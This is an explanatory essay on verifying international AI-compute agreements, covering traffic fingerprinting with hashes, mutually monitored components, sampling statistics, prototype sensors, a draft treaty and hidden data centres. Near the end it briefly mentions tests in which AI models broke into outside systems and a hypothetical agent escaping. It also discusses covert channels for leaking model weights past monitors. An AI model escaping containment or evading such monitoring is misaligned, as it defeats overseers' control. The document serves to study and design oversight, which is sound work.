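AI chips are harder to inspect than warheads because their operator can switch them from permitted to banned work by loading different software. A single visit therefore proves little. Inspectors need a continuous record of the chips' work, but the operator will not want to reveal its customers' data and its own trade secrets to provide one.

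### Fingerprints of all traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to create such a record without showing it to the inspector. The design relies on hashes, which are short numbers calculated from data. The same data always produce the same hash, a small change produces a completely different one, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.

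A device sits on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. It calculates hashes of the traffic in both directions and sends only these to the inspector, while the operator stores the traffic. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data inside a protected facility, along with a description of the work that produced that data. Computers there repeat the work and check that it gives the same output and the same hash.

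For example, the operator might say that a group of hashes from noon on Tuesday came from a language model answering two customers. The facility would rerun the model on the same questions with the same settings. If the operator had invented the conversation afterwards, its hashes would not match those the inspector already held. The inspector would learn whether the records matched without seeing the questions or answers.

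Enough successful checks would suggest that the declared work had kept the chips busy, leaving little capacity for anything else. The device makes it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but does not directly prevent the work itself. A separate check determines whether the declared work was allowed, and Cankaya and colleagues leave the rules for that check to others.

An inspector could work out the original text from its hashes if each hash covered too little of it. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each hash covered one token in a standard format, the inspector could calculate the hash of every token in the vocabulary and read the text by matching these to the hashes provided. The paper recommends that each hash cover at least ten tokens, which would leave far too many combinations to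 try.

### How each side watches the other's components

The device itself is the obvious weakness, because an operator would suspect one built by the inspector of stealing data, and an inspector would suspect one built by the operator of inventing hashes. Building a chip that both trust is extremely difficult, because a manufacturer can hide a flaw that even an electron microscope may miss. According to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and have succeeded only with very simple chips.

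Cankaya and colleagues therefore let each side use its own processors and monitor the other's through optical splitters, which are pieces of fused glass fibre that copy a light signal into a second cable. A splitter has no software or circuits, so both sides can inspect it.

| Component | Who relies on it | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor that calculates the hashes | Inspector | The operator receives a copy of its output and recalculates the hashes |
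| Unit that forwards the hashes | Operator | The inspector receives a copy of what the unit sends and compares it with the original |
| Source of random numbers | Both | Each side supplies a full number, and the device uses a combination of the two |
| Optical splitters | Both | Both can examine the glass |

The forwarding unit protects the operator, because the hash processor might otherwise hide a message to the inspector in how it sends the hashes. The operator might also try to hide messages in the data centre's ordinary traffic, so the device standardises the parts that could carry them. It replaces some of these parts with random numbers, which must be generated so that neither side can choose them.

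To produce a random digit, each side picks 0 or 1 and commits to its choice before seeing the other's. Both then reveal their choices. The result is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. As long as one side chose at random, the other could not have influenced the result.

The protected facility can work in a similar way. Cankaya's working paper puts the facility inside the data centre, and each government brings its own computer. Both computers repeat the work and check it against the rules, and no result leaves the facility unless the two computers agree.

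### How many records to check

The inspector cannot repeat everything a data centre has done without a second data centre of similar size. Random sampling reduces the work. If a share p of the records is false and the inspector checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

detection chance = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a fraction p of the records is false, each random check has a 1 − p chance of picking an accurate one, so the operator escapes detection in k checks with probability (1 − p)^k. When 0.1 per cent of records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of catching the operator, whether the data centre produces a million records or a trillion.

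| Share of records that are false | Detection chance with 3,200 checks | Checks needed for 96% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost 100% | about 320 |
| 0.1% | 96% | about 3,200 |
| 0.01% | 27% | about 32,000 |
| 0.001% | 3% | about 320,000 |

A more careful operator might falsify only one record in 10,000. If the inspector makes 3,200 checks a month, the operator has a 73 per cent chance of escaping detection in any one month. Over a year, the inspector makes 38,400 checks and has a 98 per cent chance of catching the operator. The inspector can also recheck old records with better software, so the operator has to worry about future detection methods too.

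This is a strong deterrent in the repeated game described earlier, where an 11 per cent chance of detection was enough to stop a patient government from breaking the agreement. If 0.1 per cent of records are false, about 120 checks provide that chance. The checks would also reveal little, so the payoff from keeping the agreement would stay high.

However, the share of false records does not measure the harm, because a secret training run could occupy thousands of chips for weeks and need to send out very little data at the end. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this and say inspectors would also have to check how the chips inside the building are used.

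The formula also assumes that a false record always fails the check and an honest one always passes. If the check misses half of the false records, the chance of detection falls from 96 to 80 per cent. Failing honest records may do more political damage. If a technical fault makes one honest record in 100,000 fail, an honest operator facing 3,200 checks a month has a 32 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If one honest record in 1,000 fails, an honest operator fails checks as often as the cheat in the first example, and the check cannot distinguish between them.

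### What the design assumes

Guards, cameras and sensors would have to ensure that no information left the building except through the device. Cankaya and colleagues treat this as a separate problem and do not solve it. The operator would also have to store all of the data centre's traffic. For a data centre with 100,000 chips running at full capacity, they estimate a year's traffic at no more than 1,260 petabytes (1.26 billion gigabytes). The disks to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre.

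The hardest technical assumption to meet is that the facility can repeat an AI computation exactly. Small differences in how chips round numbers can change a model's output, so a check may have to tolerate slight mismatches, and an operator could use that tolerance to send hidden information. The paper estimates that, in the worst case, a one-terabyte AI model could be leaked from a very large data centre this way in under three days. Software that makes the computation exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published some, apparently with little loss of speed.

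Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device. They point out that stock exchanges and military networks already use many of its parts, and they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They also want security specialists to try to break it. Cankaya adds that such tests cannot stop a government from building a copy of the system and practising attacks on it in secret.

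### Prototypes so far

Engineers have tested several parts of such a verification system separately. *Network Traffic Hashing*, by the hardware company Amodo, reports that a single server could hash traffic on a 400-gigabit-per-second link, as long as the packets were of ordinary size or larger. The server could not keep up with the smallest packets, and data centres are now installing links four times as fast. Amodo is also building a pilot system that records traffic and repeats computations on one rack of AI chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

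An inspector might also want the operator to erase all of the machines' memory, to rule out hidden data. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* estimates that this would take about 24 hours for a recent Nvidia system, or 43 minutes if the disks were not erased. Few operators would accept losing a day's work often.

A simpler method measures how much data the computers exchange, without recording the content. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tried this on two connected machines with four chips in total. Training sent one to three gigabytes a second between the machines, while answering text questions averaged about ten kilobytes a second. A limit of one megabyte a second would therefore have made the training impractically slow without affecting most other work. The limit withstood the basic evasion attempts they tried, but new training methods that need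 less communication could weaken it.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) describes the method closest to the neutron detector, a sensor clamped to the power supply of one chip. Software learned the pattern of current during permitted work and raised an alarm when the pattern changed. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among other work, usually within about three seconds. The software needed no examples of banned work, just as the INF inspectors needed a benchmark rather than a list of ways to cheat.

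The system raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. A single alarm is a poor basis for an estimate, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Kimpson also found that a corrupted benchmark could make the system miss training without any sign that something was wrong. The Soviet escorts and American inspectors guarded against this by confirming the benchmark together.

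Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic kept their data private from each other while running code on it that all three could inspect. But they were willing partners, and no rival governments are known to have tested any of these methods together.

### Where fingerprinting fits among the proposals

Cankaya and colleagues take their goals from a 2025 framework by Baker and colleagues, which combines six layers of checks so that an inspector doesn't have to rely on any single one. The fingerprinting device would be one layer, and others use features of the chips or sensors like Kimpson's.

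Researchers disagree about how close such a system is. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) concludes that states could verify rules for AI data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) emphasises that international proposals depend on technical mechanisms that are not yet good enough for governments to rely on. The two papers can both be right, because governments have not yet made a serious effort to develop verification.

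*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and divides the work into three tasks: finding existing undeclared chips, tracking new ones, and preventing misuse of supervised chips. According to the paper, the proposals focus most on the third task, which is also the one that fingerprinting addresses.

New chips are relatively easy to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the specialised memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce the processors. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a supervised building. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not whether these companies and their governments would agree.

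### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute is an American organisation that believes AI far more capable than humans would threaten human survival. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition through a joint executive council, which other powerful states could join later.

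The draft bans training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and requires approval and monitoring for training that takes between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller training runs need no permission. These limits are strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify.

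Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Better technical checks could later reduce the number of visits. If a country broke the rules or refused to join, the coalition could impose sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt its AI development. The American and Chinese governments have not discussed anything this intrusive in their talks so far.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready to sign such a treaty, and that it would give up the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and risk leaking sensitive information. They think the danger of extinction justifies these drawbacks. A government that considers extinction unlikely will weigh them differently, and better inspection technology cannot settle that disagreement.

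### Sites that nobody declares

Fingerprinting works only at data centres the inspector knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden sites the weakest point of any agreement, and think the problem gets worse as developers learn to train capable models with fewer chips.

The research group Epoch AI tried to find large data centres using permits, company documents and satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it located sites containing 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It could trace 15.7 million of the chips to the company that owned them, but often not to a building. Epoch AI was looking only for the largest sites, and intelligence agencies could probably do better. But hundreds of thousands of chips, perhaps millions, have no known owner.

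Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. That is more than 600 times the number the draft treaty would let anyone keep without supervision. The table shows how long hidden sites of different sizes would take to reach the total number of operations at which the treaty's ban applies, assuming each chip does 500 trillion useful operations a second.

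| Hidden chips | Power for the chips and cooling | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 16 kilowatts | about 4 years |
| 1,000 | about 1 megawatt | about 3 weeks |
| 10,000 | about 10 megawatts | about 2 days |

The treaty's limit of 16 chips is therefore sensible, but satellites could not enforce it. A site just too small for them to find reliably could break the ban over a weekend. The draft also relies on other evidence, including sales records, electricity use, informants and short-notice inspections. Informants may be the most useful of these for small sites, although such sites have fewer employees who might talk.

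Concealment would probably have drawbacks for a cheating state too. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the suggestion that data centres could be hidden underwater, and whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal them. According to the paper, nobody has established whether underwater sites could be large enough to train the most advanced models.

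### Secrets and the response to an alarm

Fingerprinting reduces the transparency–security trade-off by keeping the data inside the building, but inspectors who checked the cables and guarded the building would still learn where a country's most important computers were and how to get near them. Under the draft treaty, the coalition could use force or sabotage against a country that broke the rules, so a list of supervised data centres could also serve as a list of targets. Coe and Vaynman worry most about this danger, which hashing the traffic does not reduce.

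Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of alarm. If the operator cannot supply the data that match a hash, it has failed the check. If the repeated work gives a different output, the operator may have lied or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the two governments' computers disagree, no result leaves the room and the disagreement needs investigating. Cankaya says the two sides should agree in advance on an investigation that reveals more at each stage until it establishes whether the cause was a fault or cheating. The working paper does not specify what that investigation would involve, because that is partly a political question.

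Under the INF Treaty, a suspicious reading meant that the Soviet side had to open the canister. After a suspicious result at a data centre, the two governments could first repeat the work on different machines, then check more records from the same hours, and finally let engineers examine the equipment. An honest operator could accept the first two steps without giving up much. The last might expose trade secrets, so the operator would probably resist that step whether or not it had cheated.

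The rules would also need frequent changes, and the two sides could disagree over each one. AMC Insights (2026) proposes an AI inspectorate modelled on the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. It notes that the procedures for chemical weapons have changed little since 1997, whereas AI's abilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months.

### Permitted work can still go wrong

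Even a perfect system would show only what a computer did, not what an AI model will do next. The INF detectors measured a property that directly showed whether a missile was banned. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent property.

An agreement could require each model to pass safety tests before anyone used it. Fingerprinting could then confirm that the operator ran only the approved model, but not that the tests were good. Anthropic had set up the tests in which its models broke into outside systems. An operator could have declared such a test truthfully, and every record would have matched the declaration.

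The records could still help after such an accident. A government that claimed an AI agent had escaped by mistake could show, inside the protected facility, the instructions the agent had received, and the hashes would prove that nobody had rewritten them since. This would make a warning through the US–China incident channel more believable, although a government planning an attack could also have written innocent-looking instructions in advance.

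Data-centre checks would miss much of the automated control that such an agreement might eventually need to cover. Running a program that balances a power grid takes far less computing power than training a large AI model, and a satellite can carry its own collision-avoidance software. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive fields such as weapons. An inspector would have to examine the device itself, and few armed forces would hand one over to a rival.
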